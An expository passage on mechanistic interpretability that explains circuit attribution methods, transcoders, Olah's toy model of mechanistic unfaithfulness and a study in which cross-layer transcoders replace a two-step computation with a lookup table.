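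EAP-IG has nevertheless become a standard tool. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses it to find all its circuits, *MINAR* (2026) adapts it to networks that process graphs, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to find where to edit a model's knowledge. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing ways of finding circuits, and attribution methods performed among the best.

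Researchers are also returning to propagation methods for this purpose. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP-IG alongside relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal from LRP and needs only one backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in the benchmark's two best attribution methods with relevance patching. LRP can be used here even though it violates implementation invariance, because researchers are asking about the graph. They still have to worry that the scores depend on details such as which value the network subtracts from which.

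### Replacing a part with a readable copy

Attribution between parts measures how strongly they are connected but does not explain what each part does. The MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, are the hardest parts of a transformer to interpret because one interpretable unit can depend on a very large number of neurons. A transcoder replaces such a block with many more units than the block has neurons, only a few of which are active at a time.

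Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define the transcoder as follows. For a block's input x,

u = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

TC(x) = W₂u + b₂

Here u lists the activations of the units, and training chooses the weights to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖u‖₁

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the block's output. The second sums the activations, so training favours few active units. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

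Transcoders make the connections between units easy to read. If we leave attention aside, the contribution of a unit in one transcoder to a unit in a later one is the first unit's activation times a number that depends only on the weights, so it is the same for all inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind test, they could interpret 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder units, compared with 38 of 50 for a sparse autoencoder. One unit in GPT-2 small responded to endings of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski".

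Researchers who swap every block for its transcoder study the circuits of the resulting replacement model in place of the original's. Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term of the training objective the faithfulness loss, but it compares only outputs. The question about equivalent networks therefore also arises for a single block. A transcoder could produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, in which case the circuit would describe the replacement model rather than the original.

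### Olah's toy model

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, calls the missing property mechanistic faithfulness. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), he constructs a case where a transcoder lacks it. He presents the results as preliminary.

The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, with two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most numbers in the training data are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the original neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeats one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in about 5 per cent of the examples. The transcoder now develops an extra unit that responds to p as a whole and outputs p. The original network has no such unit and processes p like any other input.

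A simplified version with three numbers that are never negative shows why training rewards this. Each number then equals its absolute value, so three units that copy the inputs, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃), are enough. An alternative transcoder has three altered copying units, such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and a fourth unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which adds its activation to all three outputs.

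| Input | Output of the copying units | Active units | Output of the alternative | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

On the repeated input, the alternative is just as accurate and uses one unit instead of three copying units. Its mistakes occur on inputs with two nonzero numbers, which are rare in sparse data. In Olah's transcoder, the units for the first three numbers similarly shifted to stay off at p. He found that the extra unit appears when how often p is repeated, multiplied by how strongly training penalises active units, is large enough.

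Olah proposes adding a penalty to the training objective: the sum of the squared differences between the Jacobians of the original network and its replacement. A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. At p, each output of the original network depends only on its own input, so its Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In our alternative, all nine entries are 1, because raising any one input raises all three outputs. The penalty at p is therefore 6 for the alternative and 0 for the copying units. To save computation, Olah compares the Jacobians only along random directions.

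In his experiment, this penalty removed the extra unit, but the remaining units stayed slightly distorted. He warns that a transcoder might learn units that correct the derivatives while being barely active. He also notes that real networks probably use the same neurons for several concepts, which blurs their Jacobian, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

Derivatives depend only on the function, so the remedy is itself implementation invariant. It catches the memorising unit because the two functions differ close to p, but it cannot distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same function, such as D and E, the equivalent ReLU networks with two hidden neurons each. If the original block works like D, a transcoder that works like E matches its outputs exactly, and its derivatives everywhere except at the two corners. The sparsity term even favours E, which has no active units between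 1 and 5, where D has two.

Olah expects such divergence to be limited in practice, because each transcoder replaces one block and has to reproduce the model's actual values after that block. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same program.

### Transcoders that skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders loosen that bound. A unit in an ordinary transcoder writes only to its own layer's output, whereas a unit in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to all later layers. When several layers work on the same concept, one unit can represent it across all of them, which keeps circuits small. The 2026 study *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that this can also hide steps in the model's computation.

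The researchers built a network by hand that answers whether a differs from b and c also differs from d, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer makes the comparisons:

e₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), e₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

e₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), e₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e₁ and e₂ is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same holds for e₃ and e₄ with c and d. The second layer combines the results:

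o = ReLU(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ − 1)

The output o is 1 only if both pairs differ.

They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the values after both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer units was ever active. Eight first-layer units produced all the values. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. In the original network, o depends on the comparisons, and cutting the link between the layers destroys the answer. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, recovered both steps.

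The researchers say the training objective causes this. The penalty for an active unit grows with the length of all its output weights taken as a single vector, so letting the unit write to more layers adds little to the penalty. A unit that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while four separate units would incur four times the penalty.

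Their evidence from real language models is weaker, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows the true circuits. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the predicted word came from the first two layers according to the cross-layer transcoder, but about equally from all layers according to the ordinary ones.

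They also looked at how Gemma completes a well-known software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the circuit found with ordinary transcoders, general units for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with units for "sell" and related words. The verb units also responded to 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and to none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these units, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. The test supports the ordinary transcoders' account, but the researchers allow that some of its structure may be an artefact of those transcoders. There may not even be one true circuit, given how many explanations Méloux and colleagues found for a tiny network.

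One possible fix is to penalize a unit separately for each layer it writes to. The researchers had not tried this, but a reader who tried it on a different model, Qwen 3, reported little change in how the active units were spread across the layers.

### Is faithfulness more than correct behaviour?

Another reader asked the researchers for inputs on which the replacement and the original give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. He thought faithfulness was about behaviour on new inputs. One of the researchers liked the test but disagreed with this definition, because two models could both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and comparing their outputs would never reveal the difference. The reader replied that he cares about unfaithfulness only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions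 about new inputs.

The suggested test can fail even for the toy network. A single layer of four units can compute the answer in one step. The first unit is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the other three reverse the sign of a − b, of c − d, or of both. The sum of the four equals o for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two versions differ only outside that range, such as at (2, −1, 1, 1), where the original outputs 1 and the one-step version outputs 0.

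A third reader wondered whether the circuit matters if one layer can do the task. The researcher answered that a transcoder is supposed to teach people how the original model solved the task, not to reconstruct perfectly.

It matters whether anyone will change the network, as it does in the dispute over implementation invariance. Suppose an engineer removes the link between the two layers of the toy network. She would expect the answers to stay correct if she relied on the one-step circuit, because its output comes directly from a, b, c and d. But the real network would output 0 for all 16 inputs.
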